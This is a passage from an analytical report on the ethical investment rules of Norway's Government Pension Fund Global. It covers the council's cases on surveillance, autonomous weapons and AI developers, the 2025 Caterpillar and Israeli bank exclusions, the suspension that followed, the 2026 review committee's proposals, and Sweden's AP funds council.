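A social media platform's contribution to abuses is harder to establish than Cognyte's. Its software may spread a hateful post to many people, but a user wrote the post and someone else committed the violence. The platform supplies the same service to everyone, and it may not know who the attacker is until after the attack. In its work plan, the council (Etikkrådet, 2026) acknowledged that digital services raise very difficult questions of contribution. It also mentioned platforms that people use to order and pay for the sexual abuse of children. It planned to concentrate on the gravest abuses to which companies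 in the fund are closely connected, and gave the example of supplying specially adapted surveillance technology to users with a known risk of serious misuse. Unlike most social media companies, Cognyte fits that description. New Zealand's state pension fund tried to change the platforms through a shareholder campaign instead.

### Autonomous weapons

A lethal autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without a person approving each attack. In 2020 the Mestad committee proposed barring the fund from investing in companies that make such weapons. The rules revised after the Storting's 2021 debate did not include this ban, and the interim rules of November 2025 kept the same list of excluded weapons.

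In the Council on Ethics' *Foreword by the Council's chair*, Johan H. Andresen wrote that autonomous weapons had gone from a hypothetical risk to a real one over eight years. The council had voiced concern about them in 2015, and the first confirmed use of an autonomous drone in war came in 2020. When Andresen wrote, the council knew of no company in the fund that made them.

The omission matters less for the large arms manufacturers, because the fund already excludes many of them, including Lockheed Martin, Northrop Grumman and BAE Systems, over nuclear weapons. Most of the companies the omission leaves eligible are drone makers and software suppliers with no nuclear business.

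The criterion on arms sales could still apply to such a company, but only after the buyer had misused the weapons. The council would need authoritative reports that the buyer had seriously and systematically broken the rules of war, for instance in how it chose targets. The weapons would have to be of a type that can be used against civilians in particular, and deliveries would have to be recent or continuing.

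Adding autonomous weapons to the list would avoid that wait but raise a problem the council has already faced with nuclear weapons. A nuclear weapon has hundreds of specially made components, and in 2017 the council hired an expert to help decide which ones were important enough to justify excluding their makers. With an autonomous weapon, the council would have to decide whether a company that supplied a general AI model, which the weapon's maker then adapted, had made a key component.

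### AI developers in the fund

Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft all develop AI models, and none of them was excluded or under observation at the end of 2025. None of the recommendations published that year concerned an AI developer. The council may still have examined one, since it does not name most of the companies it assesses, and its human rights cases in 2025 included abuses linked to digital technology. Since November 2025 it has sent its findings on new cases to Norges Bank without publishing them, so it would not publicly report a finding that an AI developer had contributed to serious abuse.

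Norges Bank has dealt with AI developers as a shareholder. Since 2023 it has expected the boards of companies that develop or use AI to take responsibility for the technology, and the companies to be open about how they use it and manage its risks. The Next Web's *Norway’s $2.3 trillion wealth fund objects to John Elkann’s reappointment* reports that, before Meta's annual meeting in May 2026, the Bank announced that it would support five of the ten shareholder proposals, including one for an assessment of how the company's AI affects data privacy.

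These votes have little force on their own. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's founder, controls a majority of the votes, so no proposal can pass against his wishes. Even if the privacy proposal had passed, it would only have required Meta to study the effects of its AI. Its main value to the Bank would have been information that could support later demands.

### Harm that has not happened yet

The Norwegian rules concern future risk, so they can apply before anyone has been harmed. In the surveillance cases, though, the council inferred the risk from past abuse. It could identify governments that tortured people and a company that had equipped or assisted them. Without that record, its only evidence against Cognyte would have been the power of the company's product and some vague letters.

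The council has gone further in environmental cases. In March 2025 it recommended excluding Eramet, a French mining company with a 38.9 percent indirect stake in a nickel mine on the Indonesian island of Halmahera. The mine had developed 27 of the 450 square kilometres in its concession. The council's decisive concern was the forest the mine would clear in the coming years, home to the O'Hongana Manyawa, an Indigenous people who avoid contact with outsiders and have no immunity to common diseases. Eramet denied that uncontacted people lived in or near the concession. The council gave more weight to a 2010 environmental assessment, and Norges Bank excluded the company.

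Most of the harm in that case had not yet happened, but the council knew which forest the company would cut down, who lived there and how contact could kill them. It could also rely on established standards for protecting isolated peoples. By contrast, if an AI developer released a model that might help someone make a biological weapon, experts could disagree about how much the model helped, the victims would be unknown, and the best evidence would probably be the developer's own tests. If the developer withheld the results, the council could count that against the company only where the risk already looked high.

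Politicians can remove the need for such evidence by banning a product, as they did with nuclear weapons. A similar rule for AI would have to define which models no company in the fund may build, and enough Norwegians would have to support it.

The council has used the general clause in the conduct rules for cases of cruelty to animals, damage to cultural heritage and support for Russia's war in Ukraine. It could try to use this clause against a developer that released a model after the developer's own tests had shown it to be dangerous. It would have to show that the release broke a fundamental norm, but there are few settled norms for AI developers. Andresen described the regulation of algorithms as mostly regional and slow to take effect, and thought the council could help develop new norms for companies.

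## Caterpillar, the Israeli banks and the 2025 suspension of exclusions

The council has never published a finding against a large AI developer, and since November 2025 it has had no power to recommend excluding one. The Storting suspended that power twelve days after the finance minister, Jens Stoltenberg, warned that the council might advise selling some of the world's largest companies. The dispute grew out of Israel's occupation of the West Bank and the war in Gaza. Many Norwegians thought the fund was doing too little about companies involved there, while the American government thought it had gone too far.

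### A wider reading of the rules

In July 2024 the International Court of Justice issued an advisory opinion that Israel's occupation of Palestinian territory is itself illegal. By then the fund had dropped nine companies over their work in the West Bank, such as building homes and roads in Israeli settlements. On 30 August the council wrote to the Ministry of Finance that, because of the opinion, the rules might also cover "companies with a less direct connection to violations of norms". Reuters saw the letter, and The Jerusalem Post published the Reuters report.

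The council expected the change to let it exclude only "a few more companies", and had already identified one. The fund's Israeli investments were worth 16 billion kroner in mid-2024, about 0.1 percent of its total investments.

The council was also looking at makers of weapons used in Gaza, mainly American ones. Few were left in the fund, which already excluded many American arms manufacturers over nuclear weapons or cluster munitions. The council recommended excluding none of the rest for arms sales to Israel. It explained in its 2025 annual report that the criterion did not cover some of the goods and that other deliveries had ended. Its cases on contributions to abuses in war nonetheless rose from 21 in 2023 to 143 in 2025.

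### The five banks

Israeli law requires builders of apartment blocks to sign an agreement with a financial institution, normally a bank, before taking deposits from home buyers. The bank receives the deposits, releases them to the builder as the work progresses, and protects the buyers if the builder goes bankrupt. The law also applies in West Bank settlements. First International Bank of Israel provided guarantees for more than 400 settlement homes in five years, according to the Council on Ethics' *Recommendation to exclude First International Bank of Israel and FIBI Holdings Ltd* (2025).

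The council first wrote to the bank in April 2022 and invited comments on a draft recommendation that October. It sent a new draft in November 2024, after the court gave its opinion and evidence emerged that the bank had financed more homes. The Association of Banks in Israel replied that banks may not refuse a project just because it is in the West Bank. It added that this business was small and shrinking, and too remote from the building work to count as a material contribution.

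The council accepted that the bank probably could not refuse. But the 2020 review had concluded that the fund could still exclude banks in that position if the violation was particularly serious. The council gave no significant weight to the settlements' small share of the bank's business and looked instead at how many homes the bank had helped to build. It also found no sign that foreign banks financed settlement projects, so it regarded the guarantees as a service specially tailored to those projects. The council accepted a weaker connection between the bank and the violation than it usually requires, because it considered building settlements in order to prolong an illegal occupation so serious.

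Under the Norwegian rules, exclusion is not a punishment, though it may seem harsh when a company is doing what the law obliges it to do. The fund was free to sell its shares in the bank even if the law required the bank's conduct.

The council recommended excluding First International Bank and its parent, FIBI Holdings, on 25 June 2025. On 2 July it recommended the same for Bank Hapoalim, Bank Leumi and Mizrahi Tefahot Bank, which had provided similar financing.

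### Caterpillar

Caterpillar, an American maker of construction machinery, was a much larger investment. The fund owned 1.23 percent of its shares, worth 24.4 billion kroner, at the end of 2024. The Council on Ethics' *Recommendation to exclude Caterpillar Inc. from the Government Pension Fund Global* (2025) concerned the company's D9 bulldozer, which the Israeli army has used for decades to demolish Palestinian homes, roads and farmland.

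Caterpillar sold these machines to the American government, which passed them on to Israel through its Foreign Military Sales programme. Others added armour and weapons after delivery. The company told the council that equipment was hard to track once delivered, and that the American authorities did their own assessments before each transfer.

The council normally accepts a defence of this kind from makers of general-purpose machinery, because a digger may change hands several times and its manufacturer can hardly be held responsible for every owner. But Caterpillar knew that these machines were going to the Israeli army, and confirmed that Israel was the only country to receive them through the programme, apart from perhaps a couple of vehicles sent to Egypt. The army may have used some of the machines lawfully, but they also played a central part in demolitions that the International Court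 of Justice had found illegal. According to United Nations figures, Israel had demolished 12,936 Palestinian structures in the West Bank and East Jerusalem since 2009.

The council dropped the case in 2024 because deliveries had stopped, which left no future risk to assess. The American government then allowed deliveries to resume, and Caterpillar confirmed a new order on 28 May 2025. The council sent the company a draft on 12 June, received no comments and recommended exclusion on 2 July.

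Norges Bank announced all six exclusions on 25 August. According to the bank's *Decisions on exclusion*, its Executive Board had "not independently assessed all aspects of the recommendations" but found enough support for them and thought no other measure appropriate. The shares were worth close to $3 billion in total, Fouche (2025) reported for Reuters, and most of that was in Caterpillar.

### The outcry in Norway

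Norwegian politicians had been arguing about these investments for months. Some members of the Storting had proposed ordering Norges Bank to sell every company that contributed to Israeli war crimes or the occupation. In a reply that the Storting published with the proposal, the minister said the fund is a financial investor and must not become a tool of foreign policy.

Pressure on the fund grew in August 2025, a month before a general election, after reports that it owned shares in companies that supplied Israel's military. The Socialist Left Party said it would support a Labour-led government only if the fund withdrew from all investments linked to Israel, according to Hyphen's *If the world's largest sovereign wealth fund can divest from Israel* (2025). The fund's chief executive called the episode the worst ethical crisis of his time in charge.

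On 5 August the Ministry of Finance asked the council for an updated review of the fund's investments in Israeli companies. In its reply of 18 August, the council conceded that it might have identified some of the companies sooner. It promised to review the Israeli companies every quarter, hire more consultants and set shorter deadlines for companies to answer. It also pointed out that its work starts with finding unacceptable companies in the fund, so their presence does not by itself prove that it has failed.

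Meanwhile the fund sold about half of its Israeli holdings. Norges Bank made sales that August under its ordinary investment mandate, without a formal exclusion or published reasoning from the council.

The council had sent its six recommendations to Norges Bank before August, so the outcry did not prompt them. The cases on the Israeli banks had begun three years earlier. Public pressure may have sped up Norges Bank's decision, which took about two months, compared with almost six for the mining company Eramet.

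### The American reaction

Lindsey Graham, a Republican senator close to President Donald Trump, responded first. He warned that "doing business or visiting America is a privilege, not a right", and threatened tariffs, as well as visa restrictions on Norwegian officials. By 29 August the Norwegian prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, had texted Graham to explain that the sale was not a political decision (Bloomberg, *Norway's Leader Defends Wealth Fund in Message to US Senator*, 2025).

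On 3 September the State Department said it was "very troubled" by the exclusion, which it thought rested on "illegitimate claims against Caterpillar and the Israeli government". The Media Line's *US 'Troubled' Over Norway's Boycott of Caterpillar Allegedly Tied to Gaza War* quotes the department and Graham. American officials also raised the matter directly with the Norwegian government.

Stoltenberg answered that the government did not assess individual companies. "It is not a political decision", he said, according to Construction Briefing's *Trump administration 'troubled' by Norway wealth fund's divestment from Caterpillar*. Norway had moved the final decision to its central bank in 2015 partly so that ministers could say this, but the American government still held Norway responsible.

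### The vote of 4 November 2025

Stoltenberg told the Storting on 23 October that the ethical framework needed a review. On 4 November, Labour members presented four proposals during a debate on that statement, and the Storting adopted them the same day. There had been no ordinary committee stage or hearing, as ICAN Norge's *Hva skjer med Oljefondets investeringer?* points out. ICAN Norge, part of the international campaign to abolish nuclear weapons, opposes any loosening of the fund's rules.

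The Storting decided that the fund should remain broadly diversified and global, and seek the highest possible return at an acceptable risk. The government was to review the ethical framework and ensure that the fund's investments did not breach Norway's obligations under international law. Until a new framework was in place, the council was to pause recommendations of exclusion and observation, and Norges Bank was to stop making such decisions. The Storting also asked for greater care and a faster response when war suddenly changed the conditions for investing in a country.

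The vote was 85 to 17 in the 169-member parliament, according to Bloomberg's *Norway Lawmakers Back Raising the Bar for Oil Fund Divestments* (2025). Labour voted against its allies and relied on the two largest opposition parties, the Progress Party and the Conservatives, though it still needed the left to pass its budget.

Some supporters were unhappy with the process. Henrik Asheim of the Conservatives complained that Norway was now managing one of the world's largest funds through rushed decisions. His party had proposed a full review in June, which the government had called premature. He also noted that Stoltenberg had repeatedly assured the Storting that the rules worked well.

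Left-wing parties opposed the substance. Kirsti Bergstø, who leads the Socialist Left Party, had heard for months that nobody should politicise the fund. In the debate, she asked whether blocking sales, shielding technology companies and restricting the council did not politicise it (Stortinget, 2025).

### Were the technology companies the reason?

The formal documents do not name the companies. Finansdepartementet's letter to the council and Norges Bank, *Midlertidige endringer av det etiske rammeverket mv. for Statens pensjonsfond utland* (2025), reproduces the Storting's decision and otherwise refers only to developments in the fund and its markets. The Ministry of Finance's *The Government Follows Up on the Parliament's Decision Regarding the Ethical Framework* (2025) comes closest to an explanation, in a passage about the blurred line between military and civilian technology.

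But the letter gives Stoltenberg's statement of 23 October as the background. By Asheim's account, Stoltenberg said then that the council was examining whether several of the world's largest companies broke the rules and might advise the fund to sell them. Stoltenberg told the Financial Times, in an interview that appeared in The Irish Times' *Norway suspends $2.1tn oil fund's ethics rules to avoid selling Big Tech* (2025), that the council planned to look at companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet. In July 2025 Francesca Albanese, a United Nations special rapporteur, had reported that these three gave Israel "virtually governmentwide access to their cloud and artificial intelligence technologies".

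A few days later, Stoltenberg told Bloomberg that the Caterpillar exclusion had risked setting a "template". The technology holdings at stake were worth as much as $230 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Norway Averted $230 Billion Tech Sale With Oil Fund Ethics Pause* (2025). Asheim told the Storting that the seven largest companies made up 16 percent of the index that the fund's share portfolio follows. GlobalCapital's *Norway faces up to the price of principles* reported that the fund's stakes in Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet alone were worth $103 billion in the middle of 2025. That was more than 5 percent of the fund, nearly 8 percent of its share portfolio and over 40 times the value of its Caterpillar stake.

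Cecilie Hellestveit, a specialist in the law of war, left the council on 10 November in protest against the suspension. In an interview for Bloomberg's *Norway Big Tech Holdings Weren't at Risk, Ex-Ethics Adviser Says* (2025), Hellestveit said that the fund's technology investments had not been at risk of a sale and that the decision "had no root in reality". Hellestveit was one of the five people who would have voted on any recommendation, and so was better placed than most to judge, though the other four might have disagreed.

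The council's reasoning could support either view. A cloud company deals with the Israeli government directly, while Caterpillar sold its bulldozers through an intermediary. A cloud service is also continuous, so the council would not have to wait for a new order. But the council could show what the bulldozers did, whereas with cloud computing it would have to learn which military or police systems ran on a company's servers and how much those systems mattered to the abuses. If a company supplied the same service to ministries, hospitals and the army, it would look more like a maker of ordinary diggers, unless it had adapted something for the army.

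A recommendation would not have forced a sale. In May 2025, Norges Bank had announced that it would keep the mining companies Rio Tinto and South32 and use its influence as a shareholder, although the council had advised excluding both. It could have done the same with Microsoft, but it would have had to explain that choice in public, next to the council's reasons for selling. Because of the suspension, it did not have to give that explanation.

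### What the interim guidelines changed

The Ministry of Finance replaced the old guidelines on 7 November, three days after the vote. *Interim ethical guidelines for the Government Pension Fund Global* (2026, English translation) shows that most of the framework survived. Section numbers below refer to the interim guidelines.

| Subject | Before 7 November 2025 | Interim guidelines |
|---|---|---|
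| Purpose (section 1) | Keep the fund out of companies that cause or contribute to serious violations | Identify such companies, as possible information for Norges Bank's ownership work |
| Product-based criteria (section 3) | A match led almost automatically to exclusion | Same criteria; a match leads only to identification |
| Conduct-based criteria (section 4) | An unacceptable risk could lead to exclusion or observation | Same criteria; a match leads only to identification |
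| Council's role (section 5) | Recommend exclusion, observation or an end to either | Inform the Bank; recommend only an end to exclusion or observation |
| Draft sent to the company | Required in conduct cases | Clause removed |
| Norges Bank's choices (section 6) | Exclude, observe, use its influence as an owner, or revoke an earlier decision | Use its influence as an owner, or revoke an earlier decision |
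| Publication (section 10) | Decisions, with the council's recommendations | Only revocations and their reasons; the list of excluded companies stays public |
| Members, budget and the ministry's power to amend (sections 8 and 11) | Bank nominates members; ministry appoints them, sets the budget and can amend the rules | Unchanged |

Companies already on the exclusion list stay there unless Norges Bank removes them, and the Bank cannot add new ones. The suspension also applies to cases unrelated to cloud contracts or Israel. If a cigarette maker or a producer of nuclear warheads entered the fund now, the council could report it to the Bank, but the Bank could not exclude it.

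The Bank can still sell shares within its ordinary mandate, as it did in August 2025. The ministry also expects it to seek advice, and sell if necessary, when an investment might put Norway in breach of international law, a risk the ministry considers low. Both routes are narrower than the old rules, because a company can contribute to serious abuse without making Norway legally responsible for it.

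The loss of publication may matter as much as the suspension of exclusions. The council says it still uses its old methods and threshold, but the public can no longer check this. The public has seen the council's reasons for seven of the 17 exclusions it recommended in 2025. Any recommendation still awaiting a decision on 7 November became information for the Bank alone. In December the council sent the Bank its first assessment under the new rules, on a company with ties to West Bank settlements, without publishing the company's name.

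The companies lose something too. The council may still contact them, but it no longer has to let them correct mistakes in a draft.

### The case for the suspension, and the case against

Stoltenberg mainly argued that a fund meant to own a small part of almost every large company cannot leave out the largest and remain the same kind of fund. The government's budget depends heavily on the fund, so a poor return would eventually affect schools and hospitals. Asheim calculated that without the seven largest companies, the fund would have been worth 1,140 billion kroner less after five years. That figure depends on an exceptionally good period for their shares, but excluding them would reduce diversification in any period.

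Foreign retaliation is a separate worry. More than half of the fund, including bonds and property, is in the United States, and Norway also depends on the United States for its defence, so it has a great deal to lose if Washington turns against it. GlobalCapital concluded that elected politicians should probably make decisions with such consequences. That is reasonable for a sale that could affect the whole state budget. Five appointed experts could not have weighed those consequences, because their mandate required them to leave financial and political considerations aside.

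But it does not explain why the Storting also stopped the exclusion of small companies whose exclusion would threaten neither the budget nor relations with Washington. Frode Jacobsen, who presented Labour's proposals, argued that nobody should make decisions that might conflict with the new framework. The Storting could have met most of that concern with a narrower rule, either reserving decisions on the very largest companies for itself or requiring Norges Bank to talk to those companies first, and left the rest of the system running.

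Arild Hermstad, leader of the Greens, concluded that "if you are a big enough company, you can do whatever you want". The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights drew much the same conclusion in *The Norwegian Pension Fund Hits Pause on Responsible Investing*, and warned that technology firms might now expect less pressure from investors. Before 2025, exclusions had cost the fund little, so Norwegians could support them without giving up much. The prospect of a costly exclusion was enough to get the rule suspended. For those who see exclusion as a way to avoid complicity, a large stake makes the suspension worse, because the fund profits more from the company's conduct.

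Norway's official policy gives the fund two equally important ethical objectives, which are to earn money for present and future generations and to stay out of companies that contribute to serious violations. The Storting's decision of 4 November put the return first and left the second objective to the review.

### The interim period in 2026

In February 2026 Ida Wolden Bache, the governor of Norges Bank, described "a gap between international and domestic expectations regarding responsible investment" (Reuters, *Norway's wealth fund grapples with conflicting ethics expectations at home and abroad*, 2026). Bache said that some choices might strengthen Norwegians' confidence in the fund while weakening its position abroad, and that the new framework had to make clear who was responsible for what.

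The review also reopened the question of whether the fund should exclude makers of nuclear weapons, as it had long done. Norway relies on the American nuclear umbrella and had just ordered £10 billion worth of warships from BAE Systems, one of the excluded companies. Stoltenberg called this a paradox, and the government asked the review committee to consider allowing such investments. In December 2025, 23 organisations urged the committee to keep the ban. In June 2026, a minority on the Storting's finance committee pointed to the fund's holdings in seven companies linked to nuclear weapons production.

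According to the Norwegian Confederation of Trade Unions (LO, 2026), Stoltenberg gave the unions a different assurance, telling them that the framework due in 2027 would be based on the United Nations and OECD guidelines for responsible business. That would be a change of course, since the 2020 review had warned against basing the threshold for exclusion on those guidelines.

By August, nine months into the suspension, Hellestveit thought Norway had lost its power to push for ethical investment, according to *Mener Etikkrådet har blitt tannløst* (Gjerde and Andreassen, 2026). The government had given the review committee, led by the economist Svein Gjedrem, until 15 October 2026 to report. The interim guidelines remain in force until Norway adopts a new framework.

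## The 2026 Norwegian proposal to separate ethical findings from investment decisions

The committee reviewing the rules gave its report to Stoltenberg on 15 October 2026. It proposed that the Council on Ethics stay independent and judge how serious the risk at a company is, but lose its say in the fund's response, which Norges Bank would choose. The committee's proposal to let the fund buy shares in companies that make nuclear weapons for Norway's allies caused the loudest protests.

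### The committee and its mandate

The government appointed the committee on 7 November 2025, the day it issued the interim guidelines (Regjeringen, *Utvalg som skal vurdere det etiske rammeverket for Statens pensjonsfond utland*, 2026). The chair, Svein Gjedrem, is a former governor of Norges Bank and a former secretary general of the Ministry of Finance, the two institutions that have made the final decisions on exclusion. The other eight members were Annie Bersagel, Alexander Cappelen, Marius Emberland, Gunhild Hoogensen Gjørv, Hanne Eggen Røislien, Arthur Sletteberg, Ulf Sverdrup and Karen Helene Ulltveit-Moe.

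The mandate described growing rivalry between great powers and warned that a fund that cannot own the world's largest companies will find it harder to remain a global index fund. Wergeland and Lydersen (2026), in *Ny rapport om oljefond-etikk*, pointed out that the left-wing parties had instead complained about the fund's investments in Israel. Given the mandate's warning, the committee was unlikely to recommend simply bringing back the old rules.

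The committee described the fund as a responsible financial investor and kept the two ethical obligations in existing policy, according to *Norges Bank could take on greater responsibility for Oil Fund ethics* (2026), an article from the Norwegian School of Economics (NHH), where Cappelen is a professor. The fund should earn money for present and future generations, and it should try to stay out of companies that pose an unacceptable risk of committing or contributing to serious wrongs. The proposals therefore mainly affect cases where the two obligations conflict.

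### From a finding to a decision

Under the proposal, the council would still assess the shoe manufacturer that takes away its workers' passports and decide whether the risk of serious breaches was unacceptable. It would send that finding to Norges Bank without recommending exclusion or observation. The Bank would generally try to change the company through active ownership first, and could exclude it if that failed.

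Before the suspension, Norges Bank could already choose a milder measure than the council had advised, but it had to explain why. Under the proposal, the council would no longer recommend a measure, so the bank would need a special defence for exclusion instead of for dialogue.

Gjedrem's committee would also use active ownership to deal with complicity. The Graver Committee of 2003 recommended exclusion for that purpose and tied active ownership to the fund's long-term returns. Under the new proposal, the fund would keep earning money from a company during talks with it. Teknisk Ukeblad's *Sterke reaksjoner på foreslåtte etiske endringer i oljefondet* (2026) reported that Gjedrem said at the press conference that the fund is not, and should not be, a fund for exerting influence. Yet the committee would have the Bank try to influence companies before it took other measures. Presumably Gjedrem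 meant that the fund should not pursue political goals.

Most of the companies that came off the observation list had reduced the risk, which is some evidence that pressure short of exclusion works. But those companies were under public observation, and private talks might achieve less. The results would also depend heavily on how long the Bank waited before accepting that talks had failed.

The committee also wanted faster reactions to war. It proposed that Norges Bank plan for escalating conflicts and rehearse different scenarios. With a rehearsed plan, sales might be less improvised than those of Israeli shares in August 2025.

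### What the public would see

The committee wanted the names of excluded companies, and the reasons for excluding them, to stay public. According to Tollersrud's (2026) analysis for NRK, *Mer butikk, mindre etikk?*, the council's advice to Norges Bank's board would not be public. The committee reasoned that a company can suffer badly if a fund of this size blacklists it or even places it under observation, so the Bank has to be very careful about how it announces these decisions.

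Under the proposal, if the Bank talked to the shoe manufacturer for five years and kept the shares, Norwegians might never learn that the council had found an unacceptable risk. They would learn the reasons only if the Bank excluded the company. Under the old rules they would have found out either way. People know that the Bank kept Rio Tinto and South32 against the council's advice only because both sides published their reasons. Under the new rules, the public would have no way to count how often the Bank kept a company that the council thought unacceptable.

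Companies would benefit from the secrecy because they could fix a problem without their customers hearing of it. Some might answer the council's questions more frankly, but others would feel less pressure to answer at all.

### When an exclusion costs too much

Tveitdal (2026) reported in *Vil ikke skjerpe oljefondets klimakrav* that the committee would let financial considerations outweigh ethical ones in some cases. The committee argued that extensive exclusions can narrow the fund's choice of investments and weaken its long-term return. The old rules kept cost out of the council's assessment, so this is a large change in principle, though it would affect few companies.

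The financial effect of excluding a company depends almost entirely on its size. Based on the fund's holdings before the 2025 exclusions, if Caterpillar's shares beat the rest of the market by 10 percentage points in one year, a fund without them would miss a gain of roughly $250 million. For Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet together, the figure would be about $10 billion. If the shares did 10 points worse than the market, the fund would be better off by the same amounts. The harm a company contributes to has no such connection with its market value. The Bank could exclude a small company at once and keep a large one indefinitely, even if both contributed equally to the same abuse.

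Amnesty International's main objection is that some companies could stay in the fund despite serious risks to human rights, even after talks had failed, because they had become too important to exclude. John Peder Egenæs, who heads the organisation in Norway, made this argument in Amnesty International France's *Norvège. Des modifications du cadre éthique du fonds souverain*. He added that companies at risk of contributing to grave violations of international law would in practice never leave the fund. That goes too far, because the fund owns shares in more than 7,000 companies and could drop almost any of them with little effect, but the worry is justified for the few dozen largest.

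The committee did not change the coal rule or the greenhouse gas rule. Neither Norges Bank nor the ministry has set a threshold for "unacceptable" emissions, and the fund has excluded only four companies under the greenhouse gas rule, all of them Canadian. The Nordic Center for Sustainable Finance expected the new weight on returns to weaken both rules in practice.

### Nuclear weapons made by allies

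The fund's ban on makers of nuclear weapons would remain, except for companies based in a country that is an ally of Norway and is recognised as a nuclear-weapon state by the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons. The treaty recognises the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and China, and only the American, British and French companies would qualify. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty, so their companies would not qualify even if those countries were allies of Norway. Read literally, the exception would also not cover a company in an allied country without its own nuclear weapons, such as Italy, even if it made parts for French missiles.

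Lockheed Martin and BAE Systems are among the companies that could return. The committee argued that the security situation had changed, that NATO's nuclear umbrella had become more important to Norway, and that the companies make weapons Norway needs for its protection. Stoltenberg, a former head of NATO, again called the existing ban a paradox.

The original criterion covered weapons that violate basic humanitarian principles in normal use, and a French warhead does the same to a city as a Chinese one. For nuclear weapons, the exception replaces this judgement about the weapon with one about the country where the manufacturer is based. The Graver Committee had refused to base the rules on Norwegian foreign policy, and ministers have spent a decade telling foreign governments that exclusions do not express it. A rule that follows Norway's alliances ties exclusions to that policy. If a nuclear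 power left NATO, the fund would have to sell that country's arms makers, and few would believe that the sale was purely financial.

The old ban was arguably not neutral either, since Norway relies on allied nuclear weapons for protection and refusing to own shares in their makers does little to end its involvement. Nyhus (2026), in *No skal Noreg tene pengar på dommedagsvåpen*, accepted that Norway had always been ambivalent about these weapons but saw making money from that ambivalence as new. The question is whether profit adds to complicity when a country already depends on the weapon. The Graver Committee thought an investor's intention to profit from a particular company was part of what makes a shareholder an accomplice, so on its view profit matters.

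Most of the protests concerned this proposal. Grete Herlofson, secretary general of the Norwegian Red Cross, argued that investing in nuclear weapons would signal to the world that they are acceptable, and called that signal life-threatening. Raymond Johansen, who leads Norwegian People's Aid and was once a Labour state secretary, said that anyone who saw these weapons as an investment opportunity had not understood the danger.

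### The argument over the split

Separating findings from decisions drew less anger than the nuclear exception, but it would affect many more cases. Supporters want one institution to be responsible for the outcome. Norges Bank already talks to the companies and votes the shares, and the Storting can hold it to account. The government's March white paper, *The Government Pension Fund 2026* (Regjeringen, 2026), warned that other countries might see the fund as an expression of Norwegian foreign policy and react accordingly. Washington would have less to react to if the council never publicly recommended selling an American company. Gjedrem also wanted the Bank to have all its tools back quickly. The proposal would make screening stricter than under the interim rules, which allow no ethical exclusions.

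Another advantage is that a finding would no longer raise the prospect of a $100 billion sale. The council could assess a technology giant by the same standard as a shoe factory, and the Storting would have less reason to suspend it. But this advantage comes from separating the finding from the decision, and secrecy adds nothing to it. Norway could let the Bank choose the measure and still publish what the council found. Foreign governments would then see more findings they disliked, which may be why the committee did not choose this option.

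Cecilie Hellestveit, who left the council over the suspension after eleven years as a member, published a pamphlet defending the old model shortly before the committee reported. She told Klassekampen that the model had kept Norway's hands fairly clean and had also been good business (Yttredal 2026, *Hvorfor bytte ut et vinnerlag?*). The evidence that it was good business is thin, because the gain from conduct-based exclusions was too small to distinguish from luck and product-based exclusions cost more.

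Tollersrud quotes a stronger argument from Martin Sandbu, a Norwegian commentator at the Financial Times, that weakening the council invites political interests at home and abroad to put more pressure on the Norwegian authorities. Under the old rules, the Bank could point to fixed criteria and a published recommendation by independent experts. If the Bank may weigh ethics against money, a foreign government that threatens tariffs raises the cost of exclusion and so gives the Bank a legitimate reason not to exclude. The pressure would also fall on a central bank whose other main job is to set interest rates.

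The trade unions set out their position before the committee reported. *Responsible Asset Management of Norway's "Oil Fund"* (Grova, 2026), a study for the Norwegian Confederation of Trade Unions, asked how to bring the fund into line with the United Nations and OECD standards for responsible business. A majority in the Storting had said in 2025 that the council and Norges Bank should both base their work on those standards, according to *Innspill til utvalget etisk rammeverk SPU* (2026), a submission to the committee. The standards match only part of the proposal. Like the committee, they ask an investor to use its influence before it sells. But they also tie the urgency of acting to the severity of the harm, and they hold an investor accountable for its connection to that harm even if it keeps the company because leaving is expensive.

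The Norwegian Helsinki Committee, a human rights organisation, urged the fund in its submission *Innspill til utvalg som skal vurdere det etiske rammeverket* (2026) to build enough capacity to detect serious breaches before it buys a company's shares. Separating ethical findings from investment decisions would not help with that, since the council would still examine companies that the fund already owns.

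### Parties and timetable

Stoltenberg took no position on the individual proposals when he received them. The prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, told NRK that organisations and public bodies would first comment on the report in a hearing, and that the government would then present its own proposal (*Oil Fund ethics review stirs up a storm*, Norway's News in English, 2026). The government intends the new framework to apply from 2027.

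The parties divided much as they had over the suspension. Oda Indgaard of the Greens called the proposals "completely crazy", and Kirsti Bergstø of the Socialist Left Party thought they showed that the suspension had been a mistake. The Liberals called the nuclear exception "enormously problematic". Bjørnar Moxnes of the Red Party complained that the fund's Israeli shares had grown in value twice as fast as the rest of the fund in the first half of 2026, while the council could do nothing. The growth came from rising share prices, and the fund owned fewer Israeli companies than in the summer of 2025. The Conservatives considered the report a good starting point. Hans Andreas Limi of the Progress Party welcomed it, arguing that the fund exists to secure the welfare of children and grandchildren and should not be an instrument of foreign policy.

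The Conservatives, the Progress Party, the Christian Democrats and the Centre Party voted with Labour to suspend exclusions in 2025, and the same majority could pass the new framework. Labour has to manage its own members, since the leader of its youth wing, Fawzi Warsame, also spoke out against investing in nuclear weapons. It needs the Greens and the Socialist Left Party to pass its budget, and both might demand concessions on the ethics rules in return for their support.

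## Sweden and New Zealand: two other ways to organise ethical screening

Norway is debating how far to separate the people who judge companies' ethics from the people who own the shares. Sweden and New Zealand never separated them much. Sweden's state pension funds run a joint ethics council with their own staff on its board. New Zealand's fund has no council, and its employees screen companies under a statutory duty.

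### A council that belongs to the funds

The AP funds hold the reserves of Sweden's state pension system. Swedish law requires them to manage the money in an exemplary way, through responsible investment and ownership, without compromising the pension goal. In 2007 four of them, AP1 to AP4, set up the Council on Ethics of the AP Funds (the Swedish council), which deals only with foreign companies. The four funds had around 800 billion kronor between them and expected that by acting together they would have more influence on companies and could hold more talks at once, according to AP1's *AP funds coordinate ethics activities and set up a joint Ethical Council*.

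The chief executive of each fund appoints one member of the council's board. After an audit, the funds gave the board an executive director and two analysts, according to AP2's *AP Funds’ Council on Ethics to drive positive change even more effectively*. European Pensions' *Swedish AP Funds' Council on Ethics reappoints Pia Axelsson as chair* reports that Axelsson, the chair for 2026, is a senior sustainability manager at AP4 and has sat on the council since 2012.

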